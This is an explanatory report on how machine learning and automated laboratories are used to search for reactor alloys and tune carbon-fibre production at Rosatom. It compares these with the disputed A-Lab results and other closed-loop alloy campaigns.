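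Even a cube of 50,000 iron atoms is less than ten nanometres across, while a typical grain in Dub and Risovany's slides is at least a thousand times wider. Atomistic simulation is therefore better at showing whether a compound is stable than at predicting the strength of a finished steel. *Design of materials for nuclear energy applications* (Abrikosov, Son and colleagues, 2020) reviews both quantum calculations and AI methods for nuclear materials. Skoltech's *268 new alloys* (2025) describes a joint project with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) that used machine learning to speed up quantum calculations and draw up a shortlist for laboratories to test.

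Dremov identified two obstacles for the period from 2025 to 2030. The simulations become less accurate as the number of components rises, which is a problem for steels with ten components. The usual form of DFT is also unreliable for some materials with strongly interacting electrons. A surrogate model trained on such calculations will reproduce their errors.

### Which alloy to make first

In active learning, the program chooses the next alloy based on both its predicted strength and how uncertain that prediction is, because a surprising result improves the model more than an expected one. If the laboratory always made the alloy with the highest predicted strength, it would tend to stay close to known recipes and might never find a better family of alloys.

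This requires a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, such as an ensemble or a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process predicts a candidate's property from the measured alloys, giving the most weight to those that resemble the candidate. Its uncertainty grows as the candidate gets less similar to the measured alloys.

A common way to choose is expected improvement. The improvement is the amount by which a new alloy beats the best one so far, or zero if it fails to beat it. The expected improvement, EI, is the average over all the results that the model considers possible. For a property to be maximised, and a prediction in the form of a bell curve, the formula is

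EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − f)/s.

- m is the predicted value for the candidate.
- s is the standard deviation of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty.
- f is the best value that the laboratory has measured so far.
- z is the predicted gain (or loss) expressed in standard deviations.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is less than z. Here it equals the probability that the candidate beats f.
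- φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, or e^(−z²/2)/√(2π).

The first term rewards a high prediction, and the second rewards uncertainty. Suppose the strongest alloy so far has a strength of 500 megapascals and there are two candidates.

| | Alloy A | Alloy B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted strength, m (MPa) | 510 | 495 |
| Uncertainty, s (MPa) | 5 | 40 |
| z | 2 | −0.125 |
| Φ(z) | 0.977 | 0.450 |
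| φ(z) | 0.054 | 0.396 |
| Expected improvement (MPa) | 10.0 | 13.6 |

The laboratory makes alloy B before alloy A because B has about an 8% chance of exceeding 550 megapascals, while A has almost no chance of reaching 530. B has only a 45% chance of beating the laboratory's existing 500-megapascal alloy, whereas A has a 98% chance.

If B's measured strength is 530 megapascals, f rises to 530 and the expected improvement from A falls almost to zero, so the laboratory need not make A. If B reaches only 470, f stays at 500, the model lowers its predictions for alloys similar to B, and the laboratory will probably make A next.

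A good choice depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. B ranks ahead of A as long as its s is more than about 31 megapascals. If the model underestimated the uncertainty by a factor of two, B would have an s of 20 and an expected improvement of 5.7, and A would rank first.

*Entropy-based Active Learning of Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models for Materials Properties* (2021) shows how the cycle runs on a computer, with a selection rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The researchers had 10,455 oxides whose energies were known from DFT. They used 1,800 to train a neural network, kept 1,460 for the final test and left 7,195 for the program to choose from. In each cycle, the program picked one oxide, added its known energy to the data and retrained a Gaussian process, but not the neural network. It ran 6,000 cycles in seven hours.

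Real alloys take far longer, and 6,000 samples would take 600 days at Rosatom's forecast rate of ten a day. If a line makes ten alloys at once, the AI also has to choose all ten before it has any of the results, and the ten highest scores may belong to nearly identical recipes. One solution is to pick the first alloy, temporarily treat its predicted strength as a measurement, and recalculate the scores before picking the second. This lowers the scores of similar recipes, because the model's predictions for them are now less uncertain.

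### Balancing several aims

A search for strength alone could select a reactor steel that cracks. Radiation raises the yield strength of vessel steel but also makes it brittle, as Liu, Wu and colleagues noted in *Machine learning predictions of irradiation embrittlement in reactor pressure vessel steels* (2022).

The simplest remedy is to set limits. The program discards every recipe whose predicted toughness is too low or whose corrosion rate is too high, and ranks the rest by strength. But limits can make other properties worse. The steels in *High-throughput design of low-activation, high-strength creep-resistant steels for nuclear-reactor applications* must not contain elements that become strongly radioactive in a reactor. Without those elements, they are much worse at resisting creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, than the steels in fossil-fuelled power plants.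 *Machine learning in nuclear materials research* describes work in which scientists combined limits of this kind with predicted mechanical properties to look for fusion reactor alloys that could withstand 100 dpa at 400°C.

Predictions about whether an alloy will stay within a limit are also uncertain. The program can allow for this by multiplying the expected improvement by the probability that the alloy stays within the limit, provided the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. If alloy A has a 90% chance of being tough enough and alloy B only a 50% chance, their scores become 9.0 and 6.8, so the program chooses A first after all.

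Another option is a single score, such as a weighted sum of strength and toughness minus a penalty for corrosion. The weights are hard to choose because no calculation can determine how much toughness a megapascal of strength is worth.

A laboratory can put off choosing a single alloy by first keeping every alloy that no other alloy beats on every property, a set known as the Pareto front. Suppose one steel has a strength of 600 megapascals and absorbs 100 joules in an impact test, a second has 550 and 150, and a third has 540 and 120. The third is worse than the second on both properties, so the laboratory discards it, and engineers choose between the other two. *Property-oriented Design Strategy Helps to Make Novel Reduced Activation Ferritic-martensitic Steels* (Zheng, Li and Zhao, 2022) describes a machine-learning method for steels that need both strength and ductility, the ability to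 stretch without breaking.

Abakumov spoke of a single "optimal composition", so somebody at Rosatom must have settled the trade-offs between properties, by setting limits on them, weighting them or choosing from a shortlist. Rosatom has not published which properties it optimised, so it is unclear what the composition is optimal for.

### The steels from MIPT

www1.ru's *Innovative Alloys for Nuclear Power Plants Created at MIPT Using Artificial Intelligence*, which is based on a TASS report, describes a Russian project that started with a database and produced real steel. MIPT and Rosatom's Dukhov institute of automatics (VNIIA) were looking for better steels for reactor vessels and other nuclear equipment. These steels usually contain chromium, nickel, molybdenum and vanadium.

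The researchers' database held 294 grades of steel, with more than 4,000 sets of properties and heat-treatment settings. The program created candidates by combining and modifying the compositions of known steels, taking their microscopic structure into account. It proposed five new compositions with better yield strength, impact toughness and long-term strength than existing steels. The researchers then made alloys and tested them.

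The database averages about 14 records per grade. The model was therefore trained on much more information about how treatment changes a particular steel than about how composition does, although its task was to generate new compositions. This also makes the model hard to test fairly. If researchers hide a tenth of the records at random, nearly every hidden record will belong to a grade that also appears in the training data with a different treatment, so the measured error will be too low. Hiding whole grades is better. www1.ru did not report how the team tested the model or what error it found.

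The new steels are probably fairly similar to known ones, since the program made them by modifying known ones. That makes the predictions more trustworthy but a dramatic improvement less likely.

www1.ru reported that the tests confirmed the steels' potential, but it gave no measured values. It also did not say how many of the five steels the researchers had made or which steels they compared them with. The list of improved properties omits radiation resistance, although radiation embrittlement often limits the life of a reactor vessel. No published source connects this program with the materials search for BREST-OD-300 and VVER-SKD.

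### Tungsten borides

Skoltech, AIRI (a Russian AI institute), Tomsk Polytechnic University and the bank Sber published far more detail about a different material, higher tungsten boride. This very hard ceramic could replace more expensive compounds in drilling equipment and heat-resistant products. In *Discovery of Chemically Modified Higher Tungsten Boride*, Matsokin, Eremin and colleagues (2025) looked for a metal that would improve it by replacing some of the tungsten.

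The team considered eight metals. The replacement atoms can occupy different positions in the crystal, and each arrangement has a slightly different energy. After removing arrangements that were the same by symmetry, the team had more than 375,000 structures. Many of these have the same composition and differ only in where the atoms sit, so the number of compositions was much smaller. The 375,000 structures are therefore not comparable with Rosatom's 250,000 alloying variants.

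The team ran DFT calculations on only about 200 structures, roughly one in 1,900. They used the results to adjust a graph neural network, a model that treats atoms as points and the links between neighbouring atoms as lines. The network predicted each structure's formation energy, the energy that the elements absorb or release when they combine, which helps show whether the compound is stable.

The team built up the set of 200 structures gradually by adding those on which the model made the largest errors, Roman Eremin of AIRI explained in Skoltech's *AI predicted new compounds with improved characteristics* (2025). Eremin estimated that calculating everything with quantum mechanics could have taken years. The trained model analysed all eight metals in a few days. Its errors were a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, well below the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature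 (about 0.026 electronvolts), but the differences between competing structures can also be very small.

Tantalum came out best, with the widest range of concentrations at which the neural network predicted a stable compound. Skoltech gave the most promising range as 20–60%. *Predicting & synthesizing ultra-hard materials*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, adds that after the network had picked out the stable compositions, the team calculated their mechanical properties with DFT, a slower physical method.

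Tomsk Polytechnic then made samples with an electric arc that needs no vacuum. Their structure was examined with X-rays, and Vickers tests showed that hardness increased with the tantalum content. The boride was already extremely hard without tantalum. *WB5− x* (2020), an earlier study, gives an average of 29.3 gigapascals over 15 measurements, compared with about 2 gigapascals for a steel with a Vickers number of 206. That average was lower than the calculated hardness because the samples contained leftover boron, while the calculation assumed a pure crystal.

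This is stronger evidence than the MIPT report, because the researchers published the method and measured the effect. But a boride is in some ways an easier problem than a steel. The team changed one metal at a time in a known crystal, while a steel has about ten components, several phases and a history of heat treatment. Hardness is also of limited use in a reactor if the material is brittle, as ceramics usually are.

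### One ranking or a closed loop

As www1.ru described it, the MIPT project ran in one direction, from the database to the five compositions and then to the laboratory. The boride team used feedback only between the neural network and the quantum calculations. In the published workflow, the hardness tests came last and did not change the model. Rosatom's search of 250,000 variants also seems to have been a single ranking followed by a laboratory check.

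InternetUA's *Корисно для ядерних реакторів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a closed-loop system built by a team led by Yu Zou at the University of Toronto. The system selects alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium, makes and tests them, and uses the results to plan the next experiments. In a few weeks it found six promising recipes. One, with 36% nickel, 14% cobalt and 50% chromium, was 85% more resistant to oxidation at temperatures up to 1,000°C.

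Ajay Talbot, the study's lead author, said that most models need a lot of data, which doesn't exist for unexplored alloys. A loop can produce that data as it runs. Suppose a laboratory can make 50 samples. If it makes the top 50 from a single ranking, one mistake in the model may spoil them all. If it makes ten at a time, the first ten may expose the mistake in time for the laboratory to choose the other 40 better.

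The Toronto search was small enough for this to work quickly. Three metals varied in steps of 1% can make 5,151 different mixtures, including those that leave out one or two of the metals. The team now plans to use 10–12 elements, and ten elements varied in the same steps can make more than 4 trillion mixtures.

A loop also can't go faster than its slowest test. Hardness takes minutes to measure, but a 1,000-hour creep test takes six weeks, which allows fewer than nine rounds a year, and radiation tests can take years. A laboratory may run the loop on hardness alone because it is quicker, but then the model will get better at finding hard alloys, whether or not they would last in a reactor.

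## What has AI contributed to Rosatom's materials so far?

Rosatom officials have described two cases in which AI helped develop or improve a material. In one, a program searched about 250,000 alloying variants for a reactor material. In the other, AI tuned the settings of a carbon fibre production line.

### Three accounts of the alloy search

The earliest known account of the search is Dub's, from August 2025. According to www1.ru, he said the search was for a "fast" supercritical-pressure reactor. In September 2026, Dexter, relaying TASS, named two reactors, BREST and VVER-SKD. RIA Novosti quoted Abakumov on the subject in December 2026.

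| | Dub, August 2025 | Dexter, September 2026 | Abakumov, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | A "fast" supercritical-pressure reactor | BREST and VVER-SKD | BREST-OD-300 and VVER-SKD |
| Options considered | About 250,000 | About 250,000 | About 250,000 |
| Time with AI | Two weeks | Several weeks | Weeks |
| Time without AI | Impossible by traditional experiments | Possibly years | Years |
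| Laboratory work | No mention | Laboratory made the material and tested its properties | Laboratory checked the composition |

All three accounts give the same number of options and end in a single best composition, so they almost certainly describe the same search. The difference in time is minor and may arise because Dub counted only the ranking of the recipes, while the others included preparing the data.

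The difference in reactors is harder to explain. A fast reactor does not deliberately slow its neutrons. Ordinary water slows them, but water above its critical pressure can have a low enough density to leave many of them fast. Dub may therefore have meant a version of VVER-SKD and left BREST out. Alternatively, he may have named two reactors, a fast one and a supercritical-pressure one, and www1.ru may have treated them as one. Or Rosatom may have decided later that the alloy might suit BREST as well.

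This matters because the two coolants attack metal differently. Nickel dissolves readily in hot lead, so designers of lead-cooled reactors tend to choose low-nickel steels for the hottest parts. In supercritical water the main dangers are oxidation and cracking, and some of the candidate alloys contain a lot of nickel. One composition is therefore unlikely to be the best for both reactors. Abakumov's "optimal composition" could be a compromise, or he could have been summarising two searches that covered 250,000 variants between them. RIA Novosti's wording is also unclear, because its headline refers to "materials" in the plural but its opening sentence mentions only BREST-OD-300.

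Dub is probably the better authority on the metallurgy, since he directs Rosatom's materials programme. Abakumov was the corporation's director of information and digital technologies when TASS quoted him on Rosatom's plans for AI infrastructure. But RIA Novosti quoted Abakumov directly, while www1.ru mostly paraphrased Dub.

### How much time the search saved

The comparison between weeks and years is less impressive than it sounds, because a conventional team would have used experience to pick perhaps a few dozen alloys, then spent years making and improving them. Judging whether the AI did better would require comparing the alloys that each produced.

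Abakumov himself claimed only that the "preparatory stage" had become much shorter, and he said that a lot of research on the material remained. If a hypothetical new alloy normally took two years to choose and ten years to test, cutting the first stage to one month would reduce the total from 144 months to 121. That 16% saving would be useful, but the programme would still take just over ten years.

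Rosatom's earlier timetable was also long. In October 2024, Dub discussed heat-resistant materials for nuclear power in space and metal-oxide composites for new VVERs and fast reactors on Earth. *Rosatom Creates New Materials for Space Nuclear Power Units* (www1.ru, 2024) reported plans to start production in the mid-2030s. Neither Dub's remarks of August 2025 nor Abakumov's of December 2026 gave an earlier date.

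The new alloy may not be ready when BREST-OD-300 starts up. Rosatom is already building the reactor, and Putin said in September 2025 that Russia would launch the Tomsk region's nuclear power system, with its closed fuel cycle, in 2030. The alloy still needed a lot of research in December 2026, and reactor materials have to pass many tests, so it is unlikely to be in the reactor's first set of parts. Its use in a later batch of fuel cladding or in a successor reactor seems more plausible.

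### What Rosatom has not disclosed

None of the three accounts gives the alloy's composition, any measured property or a comparison with an existing steel. They also don't identify the base metal or the part the alloy is for. Fuel cladding is a thin tube that has to survive intense radiation, while a reactor vessel is thick, cooler and very hard to replace, so a good alloy for one could be a poor choice for the other.

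It is therefore hard to interpret the statement that a laboratory checked the material. The laboratory may have found that the alloy outperformed every existing steel, or only that its hardness was close to the prediction. Rosatom evidently considers the result good enough to continue, but an early sample doesn't have to be very good to justify further work.

Rosatom has been more specific about other materials. When it announced its steel for the BR-1200, for which BREST-OD-300 is the prototype, World Nuclear News quoted its claim that the new steel surpasses EP302 in long-term strength. Existing plants use EP302 in contact with liquid-metal coolant. Rosatom gave no figure in that passage, but it did name the comparison steel and the property. No published source connects the BR-1200 steel with the AI search.

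No paper, patent or conference talk about the search appears to be public either. Dub and Rudskoy published a talk in 2021, years before the first known account of the search. A patent would be especially informative, because patents on steels normally list the permitted range of each element. The lack of one means little so far, because Russia's patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing unless it grants the patent sooner. An application filed in August 2025 might not appear until February 2027. Rosatom may also prefer to keep a valuable composition secret.

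### Carbon fibre

The second case concerns a material that Rosatom already makes. In August 2025, Dub said that AI had optimised the production settings on the corporation's pilot carbon-fibre line. According to www1.ru, this reduced the variation in the fibre's properties, made production more stable and allowed much lighter structures. Dexter reported that the fibre's strength now varied less along its length and that production had become more efficient.

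Manufacturers usually make carbon fibre from polyacrylonitrile, a plastic spun into filaments thinner than a hair. Rosatom's composites researchers also work on this raw material, according to www1.ru (2024). The filaments are first heated in air to roughly 200–300°C, which changes their chemistry so that they will not melt. They are then heated in inert gas to more than 1,000°C, which drives off most of the non-carbon material.

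The operator must set the temperature of each zone, the speed of the line and the tension on the filaments, all of which affect one another. If the line runs faster, for example, the filaments spend less time in the first ovens and may need a higher temperature, but too much heat can damage them. A model can learn such relationships from records of past runs and suggest a better combination of settings. Rosatom has not disclosed which settings its AI changed or what kind of model it used.

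Consistency is valuable because carbon fibre is brittle and breaks at its worst flaw. If each metre of a filament has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 100 metres is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

Engineers therefore can't design a part around the average strength. They use a lower value that nearly all of the material will exceed. If strength follows a bell curve, 99% of pieces are stronger than

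design strength = m − 2.33s,

where m is the average strength and s is its standard deviation.

The following example is invented, except for the average of 4.9 gigapascals, which Dub gave in November 2024 for Rosatom's main fibre. Suppose better settings cut the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3 gigapascals without changing the average.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength (GPa) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
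| Standard deviation (GPa) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Design strength (GPa) | 3.74 | 4.20 |
| Fibre needed to carry 100 kilonewtons (mm²) | 26.8 | 23.8 |

The part needs about 11% less fibre, although the average fibre is no stronger than before. To get the same saving without reducing the variation, the manufacturer would have to raise the average strength to about 5.4 gigapascals. Rosatom is trying to raise the average as well, and Dub's target for 2030 was 7 gigapascals. Real designs also include a safety factor and allow for the resin that holds the fibres together, but reducing the variation still reduces the amount of fibre needed.

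More consistent strength would make only some products lighter. Rosatom's *Stronger Fiber* lists high-pressure tanks and wind turbine blades among the uses of its composites. A tank must not burst, so a higher design strength lets the manufacturer use a thinner wall. With a long blade, the main concern is often that it will bend too far and hit the tower. More consistent strength does little to prevent that, because bending depends on the fibre's stiffness.

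Neither Dub nor Dexter said how much the variation fell, or what any structure weighed before and after the change. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from AI, because a pilot line's product often gets more consistent anyway as engineers fix faults and learn how the equipment behaves. A fair test would alternate between the old settings and the AI's settings for several weeks, using the same batch of raw material. Even if the AI's settings did better, they might need more work on a larger line, and Rosatom expected its carbon-fibre output to grow about 15-fold by 2030.

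Even so, the claim is quite believable. Tuning a process is easier than inventing an alloy, because the production line generates new data every day and the operator can soon see whether a change helped. Rosatom uses AI in a similar way elsewhere. Evgeny Garanin, who heads its information and digital technologies, described a model that predicts the yield of good product from process settings and suggests how to adjust the equipment. In RBC's *Как искусственный интеллект и данные меняют атомную отрасль* (2026), he put its accuracy at about 80% and said that a technologist makes the final decision. He did not name the product or explain how Rosatom measured the accuracy. If the figure is the share of batches that the model classifies correctly, it has to be compared with the share that are good, because a program that always predicts "good" would also be 80% accurate if 80% of batches were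 good.

### Is either case the automated synthesis in the annual report?

These are probably not the work behind Atomenergoprom's claim about 2025, although each fits part of it. The alloy search led to a new material and at least one sample. The dates could also match. In August 2025, Dub spoke of the search as finished, which left more than four months of the year to make the alloy. But no official has given the date of the laboratory work or said that automated equipment did it.

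The carbon-fibre case, by contrast, was AI-driven automated production in a loose sense, since a fibre line is automated and AI helped to set it. But the result was a more consistent version of an existing product, which would not normally be called a test sample of a new material. Rosatom has not linked the synthesis line to either case.

The samples in the annual report may therefore belong to a third case that nobody has described. Dub in August 2025 and Dexter in September 2026 both used the alloy search and carbon fibre as their examples, and Abakumov returned to the alloy search in December. If the synthesis line had made an outstanding alloy in 2025, Rosatom would have had a good reason to mention it by then. Its silence is weak evidence that the samples were trial pieces, but they could also be secret or still in testing.

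### The limit on AI's role

On 26 November 2026, Likhachev ruled out giving AI separate control of nuclear installations because of the enormous energy involved, according to Mamaev (2026) in *Лихачев назвал три направления развития ИИ в атомных технологиях*, an article for the state broadcaster's site Vesti. Likhachev described AI as a skilled assistant to Rosatom's staff that might become a full member of the team by about 2030. He also said that Rosatom did not expect AI to replace its workers and would need even more specialists, who would have to be at ease with AI agents.

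Four days later he repeated the point to journalists at an event for the corporation's anniversary. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying Rosatom was obliged to check AI's work and prevent mistakes. He said using AI to optimise design, construction and facility operation was a goal for the 2030s.

Neither materials case conflicts with this limit. In the alloy search, AI recommended a composition and a laboratory then checked it. A bad setting on the carbon-fibre line would spoil some fibre, which would be expensive but would not create a nuclear hazard. The pilot complex could make samples without manual work and still comply, because Likhachev was talking about control of nuclear facilities, and people would still decide whether to use an alloy in a reactor.

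## What have automated materials laboratories elsewhere shown?

The best-known automated materials laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 attempted new compounds in 17 days. The claim resembled Atomenergoprom's, but it came with data that other chemists could check. Those chemists disputed almost all of the claim, and the corrected paper reports 36 compounds out of 57 and no longer presents them as new to science.

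### How the A-Lab worked

The A-Lab makes powders, mostly oxides and phosphates, and not metals. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They looked for compounds that quantum calculations predicted would be stable but that did not appear in the main database of measured crystals. After removing compositions that appeared in two collections of published work, they had 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team had suitable ingredients for 57. The AI decided how to make the targets, which people had chosen using the databases.

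For each target, a model searched 33,343 published procedures for similar compounds and proposed up to five recipes based on the matches. A second model suggested the furnace temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and dried the slurry in a crucible. A robot arm loaded up to eight crucibles into each of four furnaces, which held the samples at the chosen temperature for four hours. A machine then ground the product to a fine powder, and another arm put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.

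A crystal can be identified by its X-ray pattern, a series of peaks at particular angles. The team trained a neural network on patterns calculated from the predicted structures and from known compounds, and gave the A-Lab no measured patterns for its targets. The network made each identification 100 times, with a random half of some of its connections switched off each time, and the A-Lab used the most frequent answer. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern that the proposed mixture of crystals should give and adjusts the details until it matches the measured pattern as closely as possible.

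If the target made up less than half of the product, another program searched for better ingredients. It was based on the assumption that solids react two at a time, and it avoided intermediate products that left little energy to drive the last step. Early attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, stalled at such intermediates. The program found a route with almost ten times as much energy left for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

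This feedback made the A-Lab a closed loop, but most of its successes did not need it. In the corrected count, 30 of the 36 compounds came from recipes modelled on published ones. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target. People loaded the powders and crucibles before the campaign, refilled them, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns.

### The dispute over the 41 compounds

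Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted objections on X soon after the paper appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then joined him for a full analysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 products, the original 41 and two more that people had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new.

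The original paper classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and the rest as partial ones. Among the 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error, often more than one in the same compound:

- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that the fit proved nothing.
- In 8 cases, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one originally predicted.
- In 24 cases, nothing showed that the atoms had taken up the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version of the compound.
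- In 3 cases, other chemists had already reported the compound itself.

Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ escaped all four in their table, and they noted that it too was already in the literature.

In many crystals, two metals can share the same set of positions. The crystal is ordered if each metal occupies its own positions, and disordered if the atoms are arranged at random. Ordered crystals are much easier to model with quantum calculations, and the Materials Project lists only those. A search of the database can therefore turn up an "undiscovered" ordered compound when chemists have been making the disordered version for decades.

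One target was Mg₃NiO₄ with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. That arrangement should give an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the A-Lab's pattern had none there. The crystal's repeating unit measured 4.203 ångströms, compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The sample had the right composition, but chemists had already studied such mixtures for years as catalysts. For another target, an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that could have shown whether the A-Lab had made it lies at 9.3°, and the lab's scans started at 10°.

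Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with extra data that he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he wrote that a human could certainly do "a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Another Chemistry World article quotes the team as saying "A human in the loop is still required".

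A formal *Author Correction* (2026) changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title of the Nature paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also rechecked the other 40 by hand and found four that X-rays alone could not confirm.

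| | Compounds counted as made | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 3, all already known | 58 | 5% |
| Corrected paper | 36 | 57 | 63% |

The 36 in the corrected paper are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined for errors.

The two teams reached such different totals from the same X-ray patterns partly because they had different criteria for success. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of the predicted order. Leeman's team had to read the data off published graphs and did not call its own fits definitive. Szymanski's team had the original data but was checking its own work, and reviewers then assessed the result. The A-Lab probably made something close to the intended compound in most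 cases, but few if any of these compounds were unknown to chemists.

The A-Lab's original claim to have made new compounds still appears in the literature. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) present the A-Lab as a cautionary tale, but a few paragraphs later they praise Szymanski's 2023 work with the same laboratory for confirming "previously unreported" compounds.

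The A-Lab is still running. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes using the lab to improve ceramics that conduct sodium ions, with heating extended from the original four hours to 12. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the lab reacts ingredients two at a time to help predict the temperature at which they start to react. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) introduces a related system for materials that air would spoil. Its measurements are only partly automated.

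### Melting metal with a robot

The A-Lab could not make a steel sample. In the recent work on reaction temperatures, its furnaces were limited to 1,100°C, more than 400 degrees below the melting point of iron.

*Orchestration of Heterogeneous Experimental Machines via ROS2 for Automated Bulk Intermetallic Synthesis* (2025) describes an arc-melting machine that is a closer counterpart to Rosatom's synthesis line. The system weighs the raw metals, and a robot arm and electric slides carry them to the furnace. The machine flushes the chamber with argon four times and melts the metal with a 60-amp arc, and a motorised flipper turns the sample over between melts. The researchers demonstrated it on vanadium and germanium.

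Their sample weighed half a gram, which is enough for X-rays or a hardness test but not for a normal strength test. Even a steel strip about the size of a miniature test bar (26 × 3 × 1 millimetres) weighs 0.6 grams.

The 2026 review *Generative design of inorganic materials* lists multi-element alloying among the areas where robotic synthesis still needs to advance. If Rosatom's line can melt ten different alloys a day with little manual work, and produce samples large enough to test properly, that would be useful even if the AI contributed little.

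### The search for a new Invar

Most closed-loop work on alloys has automated the choice of recipe and left much of the metalwork to people. *Machine learning-enabled high-entropy alloy discovery* (Rao, Tung and colleagues, 2022), from the Max Planck institute for iron research in Düsseldorf, is an influential example. It describes a search for alternatives to Invar, an iron-nickel alloy that barely expands when heated. The search covered high-entropy alloys, which contain several elements in large amounts instead of one main metal with small additions.

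The team started with 699 measurements on known alloys. A neural network mapped the compositions, placing similar ones close together, and a second program sampled new compositions from regions of the map with low thermal expansion. An ensemble of 100 models narrowed these to about 1,000. The team then ran quantum and thermodynamic calculations on 10–30 of them, used the results to improve the predictions, and cast the top three. It measured these alloys, added the results to the data, and repeated the process.

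In six rounds they made 17 new alloys and one sample of classic Invar for comparison. The table lists the three alloys from the first round, the best from the third, and Invar. Expansion is in millionths per degree, so a value of 2 means a one-metre bar grows by 2 micrometres for each degree of warming.

| Alloy | Round | Predicted expansion | Measured expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3.41 ± 1.29 | 7.54 |
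| A2 | 1 | 3.13 ± 0.75 | 10.52 |
| A3 | 1 | 4.39 ± 0.79 | 1.41 |
| A9 | 3 | 5.16 ± 1.43 | 2.02 |
| Classic Invar | 2 | 1.57 ± 0.51 | 1.30 |

The models ranked the first three alloys in the reverse of their measured order. A2's measured value differed from its prediction by almost ten times the stated uncertainty, so a rule that relies on that uncertainty, such as expected improvement, would choose badly. A3, the project's best new alloy, came from this first round, before the laboratory had fed any results back to the models.

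The feedback seems to have helped afterwards. The average expansion of the new alloys fell from 6.49 in the first round to 3.65 in the third. In the last three rounds the team added copper, for which they had only three earlier data points. The predictions got closer to the measurements, but the alloys did not clearly improve.

Rao and colleagues chose Invar partly because its thermal expansion depends mainly on composition and very little on processing. Reactor steels are more difficult in this respect because their properties depend heavily on heat treatment.

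### Recent searches for structural and high-temperature alloys

In *Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys*, Bejjipurapu, Karumuri and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University in Indiana looked for metals that survive great heat, a problem closer to Rosatom's. They wanted alloys that form a thin, tight layer of aluminium oxide, which protects the metal underneath. They started with published data on 81 alloys and used expected improvement to choose six batches of five alloys.

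They heated each sample in air at 1,000°C for 24 hours and weighed the oxygen it took up. The first batch did badly, with gains above 30 milligrams per square centimetre, and two alloys gained more than 90. Several alloys in the next two batches stayed below 5. In the fourth batch, the program selected two mixtures of aluminium, molybdenum, titanium and chromium that stayed below the target of 1. This steady progress is better evidence that the feedback works than a single good alloy would be. However, the alloys are intended for a coating layer in turbines, so they do not have to carry the loads that a reactor component does.

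The most thorough recent example for structural alloys comes from Texas A&M University. In *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign*, Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues (2026) searched mixtures of eight metals for alloys that are strong, stretch a long way and resist impact. Varying each metal in steps of 4% gives about 3.4 million mixtures. Experts removed more than half by setting an upper limit for each metal, and CALPHAD calculations narrowed the rest to about 27,000 that should form a single ductile phase.

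The team made 48 of these alloys in three rounds. They chose the first 16 for variety and used a model to choose the rest. They made each alloy into a 35-gram ingot, remelted it ten times, heated it for 24 hours, rolled it to less than half its thickness and cut it into test pieces. They then pulled at least two bars of each alloy until the bars broke. The paper describes ordinary laboratory machines for this work, and people presumably moved the metal between them.

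The strongest alloys reached about 1,480 megapascals and still stretched by about 50%. Vanadium gave them much of their strength, but it also promoted the brittle sigma phase. The team's three strongest alloys contained 24% vanadium, but so did three failures. The program therefore multiplied each candidate's expected gain by its estimated chance of avoiding unwanted phases, so a risky alloy could still rank first if its expected gain was large enough.

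The 24% figure was also the experts' upper limit for vanadium, so human judgement helped determine where the search ended, and the program could not test whether slightly more vanadium would have been better. Some alloys in the second round formed sigma phase, contrary to CALPHAD's predictions, and the team switched to a newer version of the database.

None of these campaigns measured irradiated metal. *Physics-informed neural network for predicting fatigue life* (2025), which models reactor steels, explains that machine learning has made little progress in predicting how well irradiated metal resists repeated loading because irradiation tests are expensive and slow.

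### Five tests for a claim of discovery

These cases suggest five questions to ask when somebody reports that AI has produced a new material:

1. Was the material new?
2. Did the laboratory identify it correctly?
3. Did it beat a known material?
4. Did the AI choose better than chance or an expert would have?
5. Did anybody else reproduce the result?

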